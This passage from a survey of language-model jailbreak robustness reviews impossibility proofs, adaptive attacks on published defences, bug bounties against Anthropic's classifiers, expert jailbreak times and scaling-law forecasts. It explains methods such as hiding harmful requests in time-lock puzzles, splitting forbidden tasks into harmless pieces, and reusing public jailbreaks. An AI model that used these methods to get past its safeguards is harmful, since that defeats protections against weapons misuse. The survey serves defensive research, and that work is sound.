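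Dutt and colleagues allowed each filter up to 64 queries. The share of answers they counted as harmful fell from 42% to 26% for a small Llama model, and from 24% to 9% for a larger Nemotron model. They interpret the levelling-off as a lower limit on harm. But the filters had to choose among the model's own answers, so they had nothing safe to pick when every answer was harmful. The filters also mostly scored answers by keywords, and the researchers used keywords to decide which answers counted as harmful. They acknowledge that their figures aren't definitive lower limits for all defences.

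Chen and colleagues look inside the model for *refusal-escape directions*, which are small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. These changes push the model from refusing towards answering, while it still interprets the request as harmful. Some of these directions arise from fixed parts of the network's design. To remove these, other parts of the network would have to cancel them exactly, but those parts also produce the model's helpful answers.

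The proof uses a property of *analytic* functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes polynomials. If two polynomials agree on a short interval, they agree everywhere. Similarly, if the shared parts of the network exactly cancel the escape directions for a region of harmful requests, that determines what those parts do for nearby harmless requests. If the shared parts must do something different to give good answers to the harmless requests, no setting of the weights can achieve both exact cancellation and good answers.

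This proof depends entirely on exactness. A polynomial can stay within a millionth of zero on one interval and take almost any shape on another, so the theorem doesn't prevent a developer from making the escape directions extremely weak. The theorem also assumes that the two demands conflict. An attacker who can only type words can't make arbitrary small changes to the model's internal numbers, so an escape direction may not lead to any prompt that works.

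Chen and colleagues tested five open models by gradually changing the internal representation of a refused request into that of a successful jailbreak. In many cases, the model began to comply within the first 5% of the change. Refusal in these models is therefore easy to disturb, but this is a finding about current models and doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

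Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to show that a filter can fail completely if it has much less computing power than the model it protects. Their main tool is the *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One version asks for

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder after dividing by *n*, where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. As far as anyone knows, someone without the primes has to square *r* *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut. For *t* = 1 billion, the solver needs a billion steps and the maker a few thousand.

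In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random choices that go into writing an ordinary-looking prompt. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it would have to block both equally often. The model has time to solve the puzzle, so it recovers the hidden request and carries it out.

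The theorem shows that some model exists that no such filter can protect, but it doesn't apply to every model. The one in the proof looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows whatever instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues describe this behaviour as contrived and deliberately pathological. They defend the result by noting that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a flaw that people had considered an unlikely special case to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

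A milder version of the problem already exists, because some models can read ciphers that their filters can't. But a real model can still refuse a request after decoding it. The proof assumes the model obeys, so it shows that filters alone aren't enough, but not how well filters and safety training might work together. The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that have as much computing power as the model or can see its internal activity.

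Ball and colleagues also show that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing power can't recognise the harmful prompts. A similar construction defeats filters that check the model's answers, but in that proof an answer is harmful only because of a hidden message that would take far too long to uncover. People have to be able to read an ordinary harmful answer to follow it, so a filter has a much better chance of recognising it.

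### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Some harmful tasks don't require a jailbreak. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a user can split a forbidden task into questions that are each acceptable, then put the answers together. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and each is ordinary programming or office work. A model that judges each request separately should answer all ten, because honest users ask the same questions and only the attacker sees the harmful combination.

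Unlike most of the other results, this one applies even to a model that judges every single request perfectly. Stopping the attack requires either refusing some harmless requests or looking at many requests together. A provider can monitor whole conversations and accounts, but an attacker can spread the questions over several accounts or companies.

The argument assumes that the attacker knows how to divide the task and assemble the results. For a complicated project, that may require much of the expertise the attacker hoped to get from the model. Some tasks also include a step that is dangerous in itself, which the model can refuse. In a later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and colleagues proposed limiting how much a model's answers can reveal in total about a forbidden subject. They found that a stricter limit makes the model less useful.

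### An argument from Gödel

The most sweeping claim is that every set of guardrails must let some harmful prompts through. Vassilev, who works at the US standards institute NIST, argues for this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He uses a later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any fixed set of rules for mathematics leaves some true statements unprovable.

The proof is about the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Suppose a checker could prove this for some forbidden prompt *x* and a large *n*. Then a program shorter than *n* could search for such a proof and output *x*, which contradicts the statement. So the checker cannot prove any statement of this kind, although infinitely many are true.

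The theorem about program lengths is correct, but the conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow from it. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks everything, and such a filter lets no attack through. The short program in the proof also goes through all the forbidden prompts one by one, so the proof assumes that a program can recognise them. Vassilev concedes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding prompts, and that updating the guardrails makes attacks harder.

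### Instructions and data in one channel

Official bodies and companies have made similar predictions about a related attack, *prompt injection*, in which an attacker targets a user by hiding instructions in something the model reads for them, such as an email or a web page. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI said something similar that month about the agent in its web browser, and compared the problem to online scams, which are also unlikely to be eliminated.

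The Centre's reasoning starts from an older attack on databases called SQL injection. A vulnerable website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so the visitor can add commands of their own. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. The developer's rules, the user's request and any web page it reads all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part came from, but the model has only learned to take account of them, which doesn't guarantee that it will.

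This argument is about how current models work and isn't a proof. People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, and most of them don't obey every instruction they read. But because a model receives both through one channel, it has to learn to tell them apart, so a developer can't guarantee the separation as a database programmer can. The developer can still guarantee some things with ordinary software outside the model. If that software prevents an agent from sending anything once it has read an untrusted page, a hidden instruction on the page can't make the agent email out private files, whatever the model outputs. This makes the agent less useful, because some legitimate tasks require both reading a page and sending a message.

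The argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. Separating instructions from data wouldn't stop a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user and is allowed to give instructions. The model would still have to decide whether to follow them.

### Which kind of robustness do the proofs limit?

Most of these results concern robustness in the strict sense, where a single working attack counts as failure. Few give bounds on how often attacks succeed, and even fewer on the resources an attacker needs. The table leaves out the argument from Gödel, which doesn't establish a limit in any of the three senses, and the shared-channel argument, which isn't a theorem.

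| Result | Is a perfect defence impossible? | Must attacks succeed often? | Must attacks be cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Yes, if the data is spread out and the classifier makes some mistakes | Yes, under the same conditions | No |
| Data, accuracy, size and computation | Only in some constructed tasks | Yes, if the developer can't meet the requirements | No |
| Long prompts | Yes, if harmful and harmless text stay distinguishable | No | The prompt can be fairly short, but finding it may be hard |
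| Probabilities above zero | Yes, if training never sets them to zero | No | No |
| Refusal-escape directions | Removing every direction is impossible if the two demands conflict | No | No |
| Weak filters | Yes, for a specially built model | Yes, for that model | Yes, for that model |
| Splitting tasks | Yes, if the defence judges each request alone | Yes, for tasks that divide into harmless pieces | No, the attacker has to split and reassemble the task |

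A jailbreak can exist and still be extremely hard to find. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Even if a theorem guaranteed that one of them works, an attacker guessing at random would never find it. Attackers find jailbreaks easily today because current models have many weaknesses with recognisable patterns, and none of these theorems predicts that.

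Proofs about difficulty can also mislead in the other direction, by making a network seem safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding a network's nearest mistake is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But in their experiments, a standard search of at most 1,000 steps routinely found mistakes close enough to matter.

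## How much harder have defences made attacks?

Experts now need hours instead of minutes to break the best-defended AI models in the subjects their developers protect most. The success rates published alongside new defences are a poor guide to this progress, because most come from tests using static or weak automated attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

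| How the defence works | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | ASR above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every attack tested succeeded |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
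| | MELON | 95% |

Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The results for MELON also show that keeping a defence secret adds little protection. MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. An attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check, and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

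The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The defences may still have been hard for any one person to break. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, at least one of them would succeed more than 99% of the time.

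People had outdone automated attacks before. In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues found that human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests when they spread each one over several turns. Automated single-turn attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defences.

Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against prompt injection. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. They tested whether they could break each defence and deliberately didn't study how hard it was. The twelve defences therefore fail the strict test of robustness, but some might still pass the economic one.

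### Filters trained from written rules

Tests that record the attackers' effort say more about cost. Some of the most detailed are of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model. Their purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic makes them:

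1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for every item on the list.
3. Language models and other tools translate and reword these examples, and put some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
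4. The researchers train two filters on the results, adding harmless text so that the filters don't block too much. One filter checks the user's prompt and the other checks the answer.

If a new danger appears, the researchers can add it to the list and generate new examples.

The output filter has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Let *p*ₖ be its estimate, after *k* tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful, and let *y* be 1 if the answer really is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises

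*λ* × *L*(text) + Σₖ *L*(*y*, *p*ₖ).

The first term, weighted by *λ*, keeps the filter good at predicting text, which makes training more stable. The second term adds up the penalties for wrong estimates at every position, so the filter does best if it recognises a harmful answer early. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also interrupts more harmless answers.

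### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). A winning jailbreak had to get answers to ten questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports managed this for all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across several reports. Even these results may overstate how well the attacks worked, since many relied on very long answers or harmless rewordings that scored well with the automated grader.

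On a sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% with it. The input filter lowered the rate to 2%, and both filters together lowered it to 0.5%. This suggests that the filters accounted for most of the reduction here. The figures don't show how much safety training helps in general, because the participants had written these prompts to get past the filters, often by changing what they asked for.

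The prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. The researchers then built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. This version cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

People got past the filters when they could attack them directly. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demo of its chemical-weapons filters to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past the filters on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

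The 3,700 hours are the combined work of 339 people of very different skill, so they don't measure how long one jailbreak takes. The winner needed far less time, and many of the others might never have succeeded. The participants also had advantages that a criminal wouldn't have. They could see at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

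Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The researchers use a similar model to argue that partial jailbreaks give non-experts little help. They call the model illustrative, and a real attacker could retry the failed steps or look up the missing answers elsewhere.

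### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmful only next to the question. The new filter therefore reads the question and answer together.

This filter cost 50% more to run than the original pair, so the researchers put a cheaper one in front of it. If the cheap filter costs *c*₁ per exchange, the better one costs *c*₂, and the cheap one passes on a share *f* of exchanges, the average cost is

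*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

In their first two-stage system, the initial filter used about a third as much compute as the better one and sent it about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what it would be if the better filter checked everything. The initial filter can flag exchanges more readily because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal.

The final version replaces the lightweight filter with a *linear probe*, which multiplies the protected model's own activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In one example, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter.

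The probe's errors also correlate less with the separate filter's errors than two separate filters' errors do with each other, which makes the probe a good second layer. Because the probe has access to the model's internals, Ball and colleagues' main theorem about weak filters doesn't apply to it.

The table counts an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

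| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final version of the defence in about 1,736 hours of testing. Anthropic says this version adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

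The final version clearly costs less than the original pair, but it is less certain that it is more robust. If it were no better, 198,000 attempts would still turn up 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests.

Most of the fall in refusals probably came from changes other than the new design. Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of 87%, but the original design's rate was only 0.073% in the newer tests.

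Bounty programmes can also miss what the best attackers can do. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacked the probe. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues reported that automated search had broken the strongest deployed filters.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

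The UK AI Security Institute measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

The difference between these two systems isn't a reliable measure of progress over time, because there are only two of them and they may come from different companies. The tasks also differed, since the experts found and applied an already public jailbreak for the first system but had to invent one for the second. The second system's advantage depends on fast patching as well as good filters, because if someone published its jailbreak and the developer didn't patch it, the next attacker might need only minutes.

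The Institute also found that recent systems varied widely. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Even within a single model, jailbreaks were often much harder to find for biology than for other subjects. Models with published weights were quick to jailbreak.

More capable models weren't much more robust. The Institute compared models' scores on a set of hard science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

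The low correlation doesn't prove the Institute's view that effort makes the difference. Showing this directly would require measuring how much each company spent on defence. Differences between subjects within one model are better evidence, because the model's general ability is the same in every subject. Timm and colleagues saw the same pattern when Grok became harder to jailbreak in biology but stayed easy to jailbreak in other subjects.

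### An attacker trained to help the defender

Developers can also put effort into attacking their own models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for making a defender fail, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this kind.

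This is close to the adversarial training that worked best for images, in which the attack also improves during training. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences such as StruQ failed partly because they were trained against attacks that didn't change.

In a copy of an earlier red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The later GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of this type, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. One class of attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the model kept its ordinary abilities and didn't become more robust simply by refusing more.

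The 0.05% figure comes from an attacker whose methods were already part of GPT-5.6's training. Training a new GPT-Red against the finished model would be a harder test, since newly trained adversaries beat every defended version of KataGo. OpenAI says further training of this kind has continued to reveal new threats to its existing models.

All these results also concern prompt injection, so they don't show whether GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 any better at refusing harmful requests from the user.

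### An old jailbreak that still worked

Other developers have done much less. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test in May of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights. The model refused every direct harmful request, but under attack it complied with 98% to 100% of them in every subject. Someone had posted one of the jailbreaks on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged.

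Training a model to refuse one well-known prompt is among the easiest defences, so neither a basic limit on robustness nor a lack of good methods can explain this failure. DeepSeek either didn't try this or didn't check that it had worked, which fits the view that robustness depends on effort. The result also shows that a model's refusals of plain requests are weak evidence that it will resist attacks.

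Jailbreakers' claims about the best-defended models are harder to judge. In July 2026, Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have a universal method. Whether such a claim is true depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers an earlier dispute, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is, which could make such disputes easier to settle if other companies adopt it.

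### When the average misleads

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report much milder results for open models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They gave eight models with published weights 264 harmful requests, first directly and then rewritten with eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Few of the models were close to that average. The three smaller models got worse by about 21 points on average, so the five larger ones must have changed by about

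(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points.

On average, the larger models were very slightly safer under attack than without it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of three models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, although FAR.AI had jailbroken it almost every time.

The two tests' results can differ this much because Maple and colleagues average over all their attacks, while an attacker will use the best one. If one attack out of eleven always worked and the other ten never did, the average success rate would be 9%, but anyone who knew the right attack would succeed every time. In the benchmark, role play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encodings and several other types did so 12% to 15% of the time.

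The average also combines subjects with very different results. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content.

Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might look safer under attack. It may not understand the rewritten request, or it may refuse because it recognises the style of a jailbreak. The automated judge may also miss a disguised harmful answer.

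The judge's errors are a serious problem. On answers that people had labelled, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, even a perfectly safe model would score 37.9% on the benchmark, about twice the average the researchers measured under attack. The judge must therefore have been more accurate on most of the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, but nobody knows by how much. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as precise.

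### The newest models

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, though there may have been less serious ones. The card also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. If Fable's filters kept working while the model itself became slightly more willing to answer, then much of Fable's protection comes from the filters.

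Anthropic kept this arrangement in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic therefore relies on checking who its users are as well as detecting harmful requests.

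Developers can react quickly to a particular jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But this is a result against a known attack, like many of the results that Nasr and colleagues overturned, so it can't show how well the filter would work against an attacker who had studied it.

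Gray Swan's estimates for single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon don't show how long it would take to find a universal jailbreak for either model.

### What the defences cost

Attacks are so rare that even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many harmless users for each attacker. Suppose one message in a million is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless messages would then refuse about 500 of them for every real attempt.

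These mistakes fall mostly on people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to block. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. The model still refuses some work with both good and harmful uses, including in virology and toxicology. If Anthropic made the cut by relaxing the filters instead of making them more accurate, it probably made some attacks easier too.

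Filters hinder honest users less when they trigger a weaker answer instead of a refusal. When Fable 5's filters detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic says that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work. An honest security researcher still gets help, but not from the newer model.

Computing power is no longer a major obstacle to defence, at least for a company that can build a probe into its own model. Coverage is a bigger problem. Anthropic's red-teaming of its classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a filter can be strict without blocking much useful work. Cybersecurity requests are harder to filter because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. Protection also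 varies between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models varies more than a hundredfold.

None of these filters protects a model once its weights are public. Anyone running the model can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the model's refusal training, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. The Institute sees some early promise in leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, but it isn't yet clear how well this works in practice.

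In December 2025, the Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, strong filters on a closed model keep a dangerous ability from most attackers for only about that long, because by then an open model has the same ability without the filters. The Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments and others can use it to prepare.

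## Can past red-teaming forecast how defences will improve?

An adaptation buffer is useful only while the filters on closed models hold, so planning around a buffer requires some idea of how robust those filters will be in a year or two. At least one forecast of robustness is old enough to check. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best results that would be achieved on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other three measured ordinary abilities.

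| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Robust accuracy stayed within its range, but it was the only result below the forecast.

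The forecast missed by only 3.8 points, but the record had not improved at all. The 66.56% record on RobustBench dates from March 2021, five months before the contest opened. The next higher entries are from 2023, when one model reached 70.69%, so the forecasters were about a year too early. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the best MATH score had meanwhile risen from 6.9% to 69.6%, and the best MMLU score to 86.4%.

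Some forecasters had become better at predicting models' abilities by then. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 and those of Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were close to the results, though Hypermind's participants again underestimated progress on MMLU. Steinhardt's 2023 review scores only the mathematics and exam forecasts, so it doesn't show whether anyone had improved at predicting robustness.

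One missed forecast can't show that people are generally too optimistic about robustness. The prizes were small, and Hypermind limited how much uncertainty a participant could express. But the conditions were unusually good for forecasting, because the images, the attacker's limits and the scoring all stayed the same, advantages that forecasts about jailbreaks don't have.

### Model size and computing power

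Instead of asking people, researchers can fit a *scaling law*, a curve that relates a result to model size or computing power. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for two families of open language models, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests used models trained to classify text, for example to recognise spam or positive film reviews, rather than jailbreaks, because even very small models can classify text. The attacks added text to the end of an input, either at random or by searching for text that would cause a mistake.

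Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Among chat models that had received safety training, the larger ones resisted harmful requests better. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they need, also found that the benefits of size differ between types of attack.

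Attackers got steadier returns. The more computing power they spent, the more often they succeeded, even against models with adversarial training. Howe and colleagues then compared the computing power *D* that a defender spends on adversarial training with the power *A* that an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate, such as 2%. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line, so

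*A* = *c* × *D*^*s*,

where *c* and *s* are constants for a given model and task. The slope *s* was below 1 for every model size they studied. If it were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force attackers to spend only 10 times as much.

Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues therefore suggest that a sufficiently large model might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. The comparison may also understate the defender's position, since a developer trains a model once, whereas the attackers in these experiments ran a new search for every input.

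Using this result to forecast jailbreaks would mean extrapolating a long way. In one comparison, the adversarial training used 0.001% as much computing power as the model's original training, far less than OpenAI used for GPT-Red. The law also assumes that attackers keep the same method and run it for longer. An attacker who uses a better model to find a more efficient method lowers *c*, and a curve fitted to the old method can't predict when that will happen.

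### Time to reason

A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computing power. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, without adversarial training for those tasks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks approached zero as the reasoning got longer, though they report important exceptions.

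The curves show only what happens when the model thinks longer about a given attack, so they don't establish that developers could reach almost any level of robustness with enough computing power. More time to reason won't correct a model's mistaken view of what the policy allows, so a better attacker can write a request that still seems acceptable after careful thought, as questions in the past tense did to these same two models.

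*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 more robust, but only if the attacker can't see it. If the attacker can, longer reasoning consistently makes them less robust, possibly because each extra step is another chance to reveal something harmful. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker may still be able to extract it or interfere with the tools the model uses while reasoning.

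The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that it helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments on models that read both text and images, longer reasoning greatly increased robustness in models that were already fairly robust, and light training on attacked data made reasoning help more. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a gain measured on one company's model will apply to another's. The gap between well-defended and poorly defended models could widen even if every company used the same amount of reasoning.

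### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers can use better models too, and one proposed scaling law takes this into account. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. They removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models wouldn't refuse. The attackers then wrote and revised prompts much as a human red-teamer would. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers recorded its best method against each target.

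An attacker's average success rate increased almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A target became gradually harder to break as its score approached that of the strongest attacker, and much harder once it was ahead. The researchers describe this with the *logit*, logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 into an unlimited scale. For each target,

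logit(ASR) = *a* + *b* × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)],

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Plotted against the gap in ability, the success rate forms an S-shaped curve.

The researchers represent a human red-teamer by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. With made-up constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the formula gives:

| Target's score | Success rate of a human attacker at 89.8% | Success rate of an attacker as able as the target |
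|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 73% |
| 95% | 37% | 73% |
| 99% | 2% | 73% |

If attackers stay the same while models improve, jailbreaking by conversation should become very difficult. In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that AI systems will become impossible to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues point out that this forecast came with no empirical evidence, though their own curve also implies that jailbreaking gets harder for an attacker whose ability is fixed.

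However, if attackers improve as fast as their targets, the law predicts no progress. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months, so an attacker with a good open model is only slightly behind. The law predicts that products already in use will become easier to attack, because their ability stays fixed until the developer updates them, while attackers move on to newer models.

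The law also leaves out most of what developers do to defend their models. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when fitting the overall curve for targets. They attribute such exceptions to heavy safety training, which can keep a model safe for longer as attackers get stronger. Without these four models, the targets' ability explained 83% of the variation in their vulnerability, compared with about 10% in the Institute's tests. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions, which probably removed some of the differences between companies present in the Institute's data.

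Timm and colleagues' random search is harder to reconcile with this law. Their script has virtually no intelligence and combines attack techniques at random, yet it found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It could do this because people had already devised the 67 primitives it used. A gap in ability may therefore protect a model against someone who has to invent an attack, but not against someone who copies one.

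### Failures too rare to see in a test

A model that fails once in a million requests will probably pass a test of 1,000, but at 100 million requests a day it will fail about 100 times a day. Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such failures from the smaller test. The method estimates each test question's *elicitation probability* *p*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This can distinguish between two models that both pass the test, for example if the riskiest question has *p* = 0.001 for one and *p* = 10⁻⁹ for the other.

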